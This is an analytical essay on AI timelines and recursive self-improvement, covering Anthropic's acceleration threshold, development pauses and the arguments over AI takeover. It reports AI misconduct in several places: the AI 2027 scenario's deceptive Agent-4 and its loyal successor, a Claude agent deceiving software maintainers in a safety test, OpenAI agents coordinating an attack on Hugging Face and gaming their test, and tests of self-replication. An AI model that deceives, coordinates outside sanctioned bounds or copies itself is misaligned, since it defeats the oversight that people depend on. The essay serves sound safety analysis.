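A simple extrapolation shows why some people expect long autonomous projects soon. A working month is about 167 hours. The number of doublings needed to reach it from METR's 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 is

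n = log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

This takes about 14 months if the recent pace of one doubling about every four months continues, and about 24 months at the 2019 to 2025 average of one every seven months. The same calculation from other starting points gives much later dates.

| Starting point | Doublings | Date at 4 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 50% success on METR's tasks, March 2026 | 3.4 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
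| 4 hours, 80% success on METR's tasks, March 2026 | 5.4 | End of 2027 | Spring 2029 |
| 16 minutes, 80% success on real work at OpenAI, October 2026 | 9.3 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |

The 16 hours in the first row is only a lower bound, because METR's present tasks can't reliably measure more. If the true figure was 32 hours, the extrapolation would reach a month of work (167 hours) one doubling sooner. METR would also need new and much longer tasks to confirm that a model had reached 167 hours.

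Ramez Naam, a technology writer, supplied the other two starting points. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares the METR trend with data from inside AI companies. Models succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. OpenAI's figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on test scores were 33 times OpenAI's figure.

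Part of this gap arises because METR times tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer would need. A specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times faster, which would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. The rest probably reflects how untidy real work is.

Naam's more worrying finding for optimists is that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. If that continues, even the dates in the last row are too early. But four months is a short period, and a company's employees may give a better model harder work.

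Reaching a month would show that a model can plan in some useful sense, but not that it learns from one project to the next.

### Why the medians lie decades apart

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Replacing AI researchers is a narrower goal than replacing every office worker, and both are easier than replacing plumbers. But in the AI Impacts survey, wording seems to have mattered even when the content barely changed. A machine that can do every task should also be able to do every job, yet the researchers' forecast for every job was 69 years later than their forecast for every task. The median from any one survey question therefore deserves less weight than its precision implies.

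More of the difference between the forecasts comes from the conditions they assume. AI Futures describes what could happen if nobody slows down, while a Metaculus forecaster has to allow for regulation, accidents and companies that decide to wait.

People also disagree about how much automating AI research would speed up progress in other fields. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the METR report is evidence only about automating AI research. Building an AI that outperforms experts in every field may require data from those fields, which automated researchers can't produce just by working faster. He also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably caused some of Anthropic's speed-up. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes a related argument from the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas,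 who find that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive.

Tadepalli's first objection seems strong, and it applies especially to memory. Automated researchers might discover a better way for models to learn on the job, but testing it would mean watching systems work for months. Lifland agrees that a shortage of data could delay progress a bit, though not enough to move his median out of 2027.

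Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher test scores. But someone who thinks the tests reveal little about real work can expect rapid gains on them and still expect AGI to arrive late. Epoch gives this view of the tests as a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize, so higher scores alone would not settle their disagreement.

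New evidence sometimes brings forecasts closer together. In August, a commenter on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not converged as the dates approached, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Three months later, both had moved their medians for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027 because of the METR report. Patel has also changed his forecast and, according to a heading in Mowshowitz's post, expects superintelligence by 2030. Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings, then became less comfortable with them as he thought about what else could explain the speed-up.

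## How fast capable models could become self-improving ones

The forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 depend on recursive self-improvement, in which models that can plan, reason and remember do AI research, the research produces better models, and those models do the next round of research faster. In its full form, a model builds its successor without human involvement, which Amodei says today's systems can't do. AI companies already run a partial version, in which people direct the research and models do a lot of the work.

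### A simple model of the loop

Let A be the amount of research that AI systems can do in a month on a fixed number of chips, and let E be all the research effort that has gone into improving them so far. Suppose each doubling of E yields r doublings of A. In suitable units,

A = E^r

Suppose also that AI systems now do all the research, so E grows at a rate proportional to A. To double A, they have to multiply E by 2^(1/r), but after each doubling they work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

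2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The table shows what this does over ten doublings, which would make the systems about a thousand times as productive, if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12.3 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |

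When r is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into a finite time, about 4.6 years at r = 1.2. Physical limits would stop this long before then. But it is very hard to measure r precisely enough to distinguish 0.8, at which the loop fades, from 1.2, at which it accelerates.

Faster progress today doesn't show that r is above 1. While people still do much of the research, a company can speed up by giving more of it to models, even if r is 0.8. That gain ends once models do all the research, and whether progress keeps accelerating then depends on r.

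### Chips and reviewers

In the model, research needs only thinking, but AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. If research effort per month is proportional to A^a × C^(1−a), where C is the fixed amount of computing power for experiments and a is between 0 and 1, each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last. With r = 1.2 and a = 0.5, each doubling takes 1.26 times as long, so the loop slows down. At that value of a, it would speed up only if r were above 2.

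Companies keep buying chips, which helps, but new chip factories take years to build. A self-improvement loop that finished within a few months would therefore have to rely mostly on existing chips. Better researchers might also waste fewer experiments, which would mean a is larger than it looks from the outside.

People can also slow the loop. If they must do a share h of the work at their own speed, the whole process can run at most 1/h times as fast as before, even if models do the rest instantly. For example, if people must do a tenth of the work, the process can run at most ten times as fast.

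There is some evidence of this in software. *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold* (Linford, 2026) reports that agents at Meta wrote 220% more code but the company shipped only 36% more features. Version 19 of the PostgreSQL database was late because models were finding bugs faster than its volunteers could review the fixes.

A company could let models do the reviewing as well. Mowshowitz cites a comparison in which AI reviewers found more than half of the major errors in papers, while human reviewers found 27%. Replacing human reviewers would remove a bottleneck, but they are the people most likely to notice if the models were pursuing something other than what the company wanted.

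### The storyline of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, follows the loop month by month at a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In early 2026, a model called Agent-1 makes the company's research on better methods 50% faster. By January 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2, whose weights it updates every day using data the model produced the day before. This is roughly the continual learning that Patel thinks is missing. With Agent-2, research goes three times as fast as it would without AI.

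In March 2027 OpenBrain finds a way for models to think and remember without words. A reasoning model normally carries its thoughts forward as tokens, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. The new model feeds long lists of its internal numbers back into itself and stores similar lists as long-term memory. These lists hold more than a thousand times as much information as a token, but people can't read them.

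This helps to produce Agent-3, which codes better than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, but its research goes only about four times as fast as it would without AI. In September it has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research itself. Its 300,000 copies think at about 50 times human speed, which amounts to 15 million researchers, but even in this very fast scenario, a severe shortage of chips for experiments limits the speedup in progress to fiftyfold.

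Researchers at OpenBrain then find evidence that Agent-4 has been deceiving them, and in October somebody leaks it to the press. With China only a few months behind, a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model.

In one ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to it, and during 2028 the successor wins the government's trust and gains control over much of the economy. In 2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and brings in outside researchers, who build models that reason in readable English. The company still builds a superintelligence in 2028, but this one obeys the committee. People survive, though a small group holds enormous power.

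The endings differ in whether people can read the model's thinking, so how companies give their models memory could matter as much as when.

By December 2026 no major company had announced a general model that retrains itself every day. Yet Lifland and colleagues calculated that Anthropic's speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The loop therefore seems to have got this far without the daily retraining that the scenario relied on for its next step. Perhaps AI research needs continual learning less than Kokotajlo and his co-authors supposed, since a coding agent can learn a lot from a well-kept codebase. But the speed-up could still stall without continual learning.

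### What the companies measure

Anthropic's most direct measure of automated research is the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. Anthropic reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The company used its own models to rate the work, which is a reason to treat the figure with some caution.

Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But many curves fit the two published figures. A straight line through them reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped logistic curve passes 90% in February 2027. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the last few tasks are much harder than the first.

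Most of the other figures show how much Anthropic uses Claude. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's new code, according to Linford, and by April, Anthropic's own Claude usage would have cost more than its payroll at the prices customers pay. Junior technical staff fell from 27% of new hires to 9%. These are large changes, but writing more code doesn't necessarily give a company proportionally more good ideas.

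In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, but its figures showed that people had still intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

In November OpenAI published a measure of its base models, meaning models that have only been through pre-training, and suggested that other companies do the same (Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*). The measure is perplexity:

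perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in a text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. A company would find it harder to improve perplexity by training a model for particular tests. But comparisons are fair only if everyone uses the same unseen text and adjusts for different ways of dividing it into tokens. Perplexity also doesn't measure most of what models gain from reinforcement learning, which is how they learned to reason.

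In a few cases, one model has also directly improved another. Linford reports that GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of a Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and raised its score on 500 maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. This is striking, but the Qwen model started from a very low score, and improving a weak model is much easier than improving the best one.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for what the company calls dramatic acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the company to observe or expect two years of ordinary progress in one year, as long as it is also plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and likely that the trend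 would lead to even greater acceleration.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2, but in the private version it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, so "less than 2" was true of that indicator but misled readers.

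METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold, though it agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it.

In September Anthropic again said it had found no sustained doubling of its pace, but its published estimates kept rising. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document it released with Claude Opus 5.5 that month, and 1.7 times in a later one for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure in November was higher, at 1.9 times, mainly because it included models Anthropic hadn't released.

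Anthropic's share prospectus changed just as quickly. In the first version, on 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened once and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

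This determination is weaker than it sounds because it rests on forecasts, and Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A company still has good reason to act on forecasts, because test scores show how fast research went some months ago, and waiting for them would always mean deciding too late.

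Anthropic gains from looking like the leader in AI, and Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company presents "closing the loop" to investors as the core of its plan. But false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, so the filing is better evidence than an interview would be.

### How solid the doubling is

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen people there. They estimate that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

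The estimate also depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. The lower figure has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, which would make the recent rise look steeper and mean that part of the doubling isn't real. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

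METR acknowledged that progress may have been unusually slow during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, and that the index could exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). METR gave very little weight to employees' estimates of their own productivity, which came from informal Slack polls. In May, it had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey in its February risk report, partly because the sample was so small.

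The cause of the doubling is harder to establish than its size. The faster trend began around October 2025, but in February 2026 Claude was still leading less than 1% of Anthropic's research. So AI-led research can't have started the acceleration, although AI assistance may have contributed. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role at first.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but don't explain why it has lasted. That argument seems reasonable but not decisive, since a company can have more than one breakthrough in a year.

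METR's estimates imply that AI alone raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. If Claude had done 26% of the work instantly and people had done the rest without any help, the pace would have risen to at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times the old rate. The comparison is rough because the 26% is a share of work, not of time. But it fits what Anthropic's researchers told METR, that most of the benefit comes from AI assisting people.

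METR saw no sign that a shortage of chips, data or new methods would stop progress in the next twelve months. This matters more for a runaway loop than the doubling does, because it concerns future progress, but it is also the finding METR trusts least. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought the company was right to make them (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

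### Doubts about a runaway

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback from AI to AI research was "not currently strong enough" to cause runaway progress. In the simple model, this could mean that r is too low, that experiments need too many chips, or that people still do too much of the work. If people are the constraint, more automation could remove it within a year or two, whereas a low r would be a lasting obstacle.

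Their conclusion came out before METR's report, but the two are compatible, because a feedback loop can double the pace of research and still be too weak to keep accelerating it.

Ramez Naam also asked in September where the intelligence explosion was. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as roughly flat, even though its models were getting much better on public tests. If AI were rapidly taking over research, one would expect to see it first on OpenAI's own research tasks, so this is a more serious problem for the fast view than another disappointing test score would be. But a fixed set of tasks wouldn't measure gains from running many more experiments, and OpenAI's progress may differ from Anthropic's.

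In a paper also from September, 22 researchers took the possibility more seriously, warning that the pace of AI development could become uncontrollable in the coming years. Some of their extrapolations, which they called tentative, had AI by mid-2028 completing research projects that take people months.

I think the evidence is fairly strong for a real speed-up but weak for a runaway. A few more readings of the same measures would help a lot. If AI is driving a loop with r above 1, Anthropic's pace should rise well above twice its old rate during 2027, even if its spending on experiments grows no faster than before. If the pace levels off near twice the old rate while Claude's share of the research keeps growing, something else is limiting progress.

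### Pauses and speed limits

Companies could also choose to go slower. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In September it paused more of its training and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but by late November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The pauses probably delayed OpenAI by weeks, too little to change a forecast by much.

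In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed on its own only to the outside evaluators. Its release of Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later looked inconsistent, but the company explained that it wanted to slow down models that could fully automate AI research, not current ones (Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*).

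Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, was more specific. Besides delaying its next pre-training run by at least six weeks, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable models. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

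With a 90-day wait, the research effort on any day depends on how capable the models were at least 90 days earlier. In the simple model, this rules out infinitely many doublings in a finite time, whatever r is. The wait would also have the most effect when progress was fastest, which is when it would be most needed. At r = 1.2, with a first doubling of six months, the doubling time would fall to three months after six doublings. Until then, a 90-day wait would slow progress but would not be the main limit on it.

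It might have an effect sooner than that. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so they were a month or two apart (The Indian Express). At that rate, a 14-day wait would delay each model's contribution only slightly, but after a 90-day wait the model doing the research could be two or three versions behind the newest one. Progress would continue during the wait because the older models would keep working.

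Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check any of this. Outsiders never saw the original date for the training run, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. Anthropic had also told investors in October that it was delaying a run by more than a month to protect its weights from theft, so part of November's news was old. These are strong objections to treating the delay as proof of restraint, but weaker ones to a law, which could require records and inspections.

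The French entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam worries about the law itself, arguing that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects the leading companies, with their many lawyers, to write the rules and use them to keep newcomers out. Both worries seem most serious for the agency's power to extend the waiting period, since a fixed period leaves officials much less to decide.

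Competition is probably the biggest obstacle. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. At double the old pace, six weeks brings as much progress as three months did before. In September, Google executive Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, and it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

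A company that waits alone might therefore give up its lead without slowing the field. If every American company had to wait 90 days for each new model, they could keep their relative positions, but Chinese companies could catch up unless they agreed to the same rule. Outside evaluators would make such an agreement easier to trust, because they could see when training begins and which models do the research. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has also agreed to let in some evaluators, but neither company's promise binds Google or anyone in China.

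## What a successor would need besides the three abilities

A system that could reason, plan and remember as well as any person might still be unable to replace people, or might never try. It would need at least four other things to take and keep control by force, and persistent memory would help with some of them more than others.

| Further condition | What persistent memory would add | What it would not supply |
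|---|---|---|
| Goals that last across sessions and copies | A record of the goal and of progress towards it | A goal that conflicts with people's interests |
| The ability to copy and maintain itself | A record of its accounts, machines and bills | Access to its own weights and to suitable chips |
| Computing power, energy and physical production | Experience of running a power station or factory | The power stations, factories and robots |
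| The means to prevail over people who resist | Knowledge of those people and of what has failed before | Secrecy, or enough strength to do without it |

Succession by drift or by choice would require less, since people would supply most of the missing parts themselves.

### Hinton's argument about digital minds

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, left Google in May 2023 and began warning that AI could replace people. In The Spectator's *'We may be history'* (2023), he said that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had thought brains were better than their digital imitations. He was shocked that a Google language model could explain why a joke was funny.

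His argument starts with hardware. As Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, explains, many different computers can run exactly the same model, so what it has learned survives when a machine breaks. A person's knowledge dies with the brain, and teaching it to someone else is slow. Copies of a network, by contrast, can study different data and then average their weight changes:

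θ ← θ + (1/n) Σ Δθᵢ

Here n is the number of copies and Δθᵢ is the change that copy i's data would make to the weights θ. After the update, every copy has learned something from all the data. An update can change the 8 trillion bits in a terabyte of weights, whereas 100 tokens of text hold at most about 1,700 bits.

At a conference in 2023, Hinton said that when one model learns anything, "all the others know it", according to *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, by the MIT Sloan editor Sara Brown. This describes training well, but not the models people use, because copies of a released model can share new experience only through notes. They would have the full advantage Hinton describes only if they gained the continual learning that Patel considers missing.

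In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton explains why such a system might seek power. He says that a useful agent has to set itself sub-goals, just as someone travelling from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. More power and staying switched on both help with almost any goal, so he expects agents to work out that they should pursue both, even without a survival instinct.

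How much an agent gains from power depends partly on how long its job lasts. Suppose that acquiring some extra power costs an amount of effort c and saves an amount b in each later period. Over T periods, this is worthwhile if

bT > c

An agent that books one flight has almost nothing to gain from controlling the airline's computers. An agent that has to keep a company profitable for ten years could gain much more from extra money, influence and access. Persistent memory makes long jobs possible, so it strengthens Hinton's argument even though it doesn't give a system any particular goal. (The inequality leaves out the risk that people catch the agent and shut it down, which may be a good reason for it not to try.)

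### How Hinton's dates have moved

In May 2023 Hinton told The Spectator that AI might become smarter than people in "maybe 20 years, maybe five years", which would mean between 2028 and 2043. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by mid-2026, when he was 78, he expected this to happen within his lifetime. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, he said superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, though he gave no year.

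Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that in October Hinton thought governments might have only one or two years left to prepare regulation. Superintelligence could arrive later than that.

Hinton's estimates of the danger have not risen in the same way. In 2023 he didn't want to give a number, but said that someone who understands very little about two alternatives should say 50%. In July 2025 he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 20 years at about 20%. Lichtenberg reports Hinton's 2026 estimate as 10–20% within 30 years. Spread evenly over those periods, the 2025 figure implies a risk of about 1.1% a year and the 2026 figure about 0.4–0.7%, even though by then he thought superintelligence was closer. Hinton calls such numbers "gut feelings", so the change probably doesn't mean much.

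His record of predicting dates is also mixed. In 2016 he predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years. According to Digital Watch, he has since admitted he was wrong by about a factor of three.

At the Toronto lectures, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings, was more alarmed. He saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (by late 2029) and meaningful risks within six to twelve months. He appears to expect takeover well before AI has the robots and factories that a fully independent successor would need.

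### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

LeCun thinks that Hinton confuses intelligence with a desire for control. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he argued that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate others. In a later post, reported by The Decoder, he pointed out that the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss, and that orangutans are clever but don't live in social hierarchies and have no drive to dominate. He expects people to design AI systems to be like a politician's staff, who may be smarter than the politician without wanting the job.

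He says in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, that he still expects machines to catch up with people in every domain, so his confidence doesn't depend on their staying less capable.

LeCun is probably right that intelligence alone doesn't produce a wish to rule. But *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that even animals often use dominance to get something else, such as food or mates. An agent without a drive to dominate could still take control of something because doing so helps with a task. LeCun's argument therefore also depends on designers being able to reliably prevent this.

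Some recent behaviour suggests that they can't yet. Christiano described a safety evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent had to get past the people who maintained some software. According to Field, the agent deceived them and had a second agent pose as a user to support its request. It apparently did this to complete an assignment, which fits Hinton's account of sub-goals. However, this is only one case, and Field's version comes from a talk.

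The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is better evidence about coordination. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They exchanged messages and worked towards a shared aim over several days. This shows that agents can coordinate on a large scale without being told to. But METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how their test was scored, and there is no sign of an aim that would have outlasted the test. A successor would need goals that lasted through a new assignment and, eventually, a new version of the model.

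Memory might also divide a group of agents. Copies with the same fixed weights start with the same tendencies, but if each copy learned separately for years, they could develop different goals and interfere with one another. Combining their weight changes would keep them more alike.

Hinton also calls the models "beings" and said in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* that they are already conscious. According to Lichtenberg, Marcus replied that researchers are building "interactive fiction". A system with no experiences could still deceive people or control a power grid, so Lichtenberg seems mistaken when he thinks much of the urgency disappears if Hinton is wrong about consciousness. Consciousness matters more to whether people would lose anything of value by being replaced, or gain a worthy heir.

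### Evolution by competition

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) reaches a conclusion similar to Hinton's from a different argument. He argues that even if some developers build safe systems, competition will favour systems that spread at people's expense. He calls these systems "selfish" because of how they behave, whether or not they intend anything.

Natural selection requires three conditions, which Hendrycks takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

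- Variation: individuals differ. Companies and armies will want AI agents for different purposes and give them different goals and restrictions.
- Retention, or inheritance: later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers copy weights and reuse data and training methods, so AI systems don't need to reproduce like animals.
- Differential fitness, or selection: some variants spread more than others. Customers adopt the agents that seem most useful, and competitors imitate them.

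Hendrycks points out that the Price equation, a general description of how traits spread, doesn't mention biology. It can be written as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the strength of a trait in one system and w is the number of copies or imitations that system leaves. Δz is how much the trait changes between a system and its descendants, and a bar marks an average. The first term, based on the covariance of w and z, is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second term covers changes to the trait from one version to the next.

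Hendrycks gives the example of a company that tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law" instead of "don't break the law". That agent has more options, so it will sometimes make more money. Suppose half of all agents break rules when nobody is likely to notice, and that this leads companies to deploy 10% more of them in each generation while the number of other agents stays the same. The rule-breakers would make up 72% of agents after 10 generations and about 99% after 50.

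One objection is that developers do the selecting. People turned wolves into dogs by controlling which animals bred, and developers have far more control over AI. They can influence both terms of the equation by choosing which models to copy and by retraining a model before copying it. In the example above, correcting a tenth of the rule-breaking agents in each generation would be enough to make rule-breaking decline.

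Hendrycks replies that developers aren't free to choose. A company that insists on strict rules may lose business to one that doesn't, and companies will cut back on supervision after months or years in which nothing seems to go wrong. Hinton made much the same point in 2026 when he said the race to build the smartest AI would produce beings that "aren't nice" towards people. Hendrycks accepts that global coordination could prevent this, but says it would have to be unprecedented.

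Whether he is right depends on what customers can see. A bank would soon get rid of an agent that stole from it, so competition should remove harmful behaviour that customers notice. But an agent that only appears useful can spread as easily as one that is useful. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, gives the example of AI systems that help people build successors that are more intelligent but harder to understand. Customers might have good reasons to prefer these successors, even as people's control over them declined.

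For now, a handful of companies make the leading models and test each one before release, so there are few variants and few generations. Hendrycks expects selection to speed up greatly once AI systems develop their own successors. Persistent memory would also strengthen two of his conditions, because copies of the same model would diverge through experience and companies could pass on the notes or weights of the most successful ones. He gives no dates for these developments.

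### A digital species that copies itself

In an April TED talk, Suleyman (2024) suggested thinking of AI as "something like a new digital species", but warned against taking this too literally. He thought "tool" was misleading because people fully control their tools, while AI systems could increasingly act by themselves. He mostly imagined them as companions and wanted the metaphor to make people think about limits. In *AI as a "New Digital Species"*, McKay called the comparison "likely premature".

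Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked about the danger of a species that could copy itself almost instantly. Suleyman answered that self-replication was very unlikely to emerge by accident. He expected it only if engineers deliberately built it in, and argued that they shouldn't. He also thought people wouldn't have to confront unsupervised self-improvement for another five to ten years, or until sometime between 2029 and 2034.

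Mustafa Suleyman's later warnings focused more on how people would respond to AI. *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025) argued that within two or three years, companies could use memory, personality and apparent goals to build systems that seem conscious. He worried that people would then campaign for those systems' rights. Persistent memory could therefore make people less willing to switch a system off, even if it gave the system no new way to resist.

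The UK AI Security Institute has tested some of the skills an AI model would need to copy itself. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes tasks from four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy, and keeping it running. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

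These were simplified tasks in controlled settings. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies of themselves or keep access to the machines. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. More than a year has passed since the summer 2025 tests, so current models can probably do more.

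The UK AI Security Institute also explains that it tests the parts of the process without testing the whole. If a model fails at a necessary part, it probably can't replicate by itself, but success on every part wouldn't prove that it could. Suppose a system had to complete four stages in a row and had a 60% chance at each. Its chance of completing all four would be

0.6⁴ ≈ 13%

If it could make ten independent attempts unnoticed, its chance of at least one success would rise to about 75%. Its overall chance therefore depends heavily on how quickly a cloud company notices a failed attempt and responds.

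So far, the evidence supports only half of what Suleyman said. As models improved at general computer work, they gained skills needed to copy themselves, apparently without developers trying to teach them this. But as of the institute's report, no model had been seen using those skills to copy itself unless someone asked it to.

A copied model would also need its notes to remember what it was doing. Copying them would be easy, since notes take up far less space than a leading model's weights.

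### Power stations and people

An unauthorised copy of a model needs suitable hardware. A model that needs as much memory as DeepSeek-R1 couldn't easily run unnoticed on somebody's laptop. It would need a data centre, where the owner could notice unusual activity or unpaid bills. Developers may reduce these requirements, but millions of copies would still need a lot of chips and electricity.

A successor would also have to replace the chips it runs on as they failed. People still run the mines, factories and power stations that make this possible, and robots can't yet do most of the work. Persistent memory might help a system manage a factory, but the system would still need machines to do the physical work. Hinton said in 2023 that AI might keep people around for a while "to keep the power stations running".

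A system that killed everyone today would therefore soon lose its power supply. But this dependence on people protects them from extinction more than from losing control, because a system could get them to do the work by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Hinton expects very intelligent systems to be good at manipulation, and thinks that even systems with no physical power could get people to act for them.

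The institute's experiments give this worry some support. Larger models were better at changing people's political attitudes in conversation, and training them specifically to persuade had an even larger effect, but the more persuasive models often made less accurate claims. In a separate experiment, using a chatbot to look up political issues affected people's knowledge about as much as searching the internet did. Neither result shows whether a system could persuade thousands of engineers to keep serving it once they knew what it was doing.

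Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that forecasts of AI takeover assume too readily that capability brings power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have almost the same brains as their ancient ancestors but are much more powerful, mainly because they have better technology. People can also use AI to strengthen their own defences, so a more capable AI system would face people who had technology as well as their own intelligence.

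Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to adopt AI gradually in important work. A system would have to perform well on less important tasks before anyone gave it much authority. Even then, its owner could limit its permissions, record its actions and keep a way to shut it down. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve these ordinary controls than rely on making every model safe by itself.

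This is a good answer to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent system automatically wins. But companies may give systems power sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The UK AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public connections between AI agents and financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new connections increasingly let agents take actions such as transferring assets, instead of only reading data.

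The Hugging Face attack gives some support to both sides. The agents gained access that nobody had meant to give them, and OpenAI took about a week after the attack ended to find that its own agents were probably responsible. But the agents couldn't keep people from finding out and responding. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, and OpenAI then moved to contain the agents.

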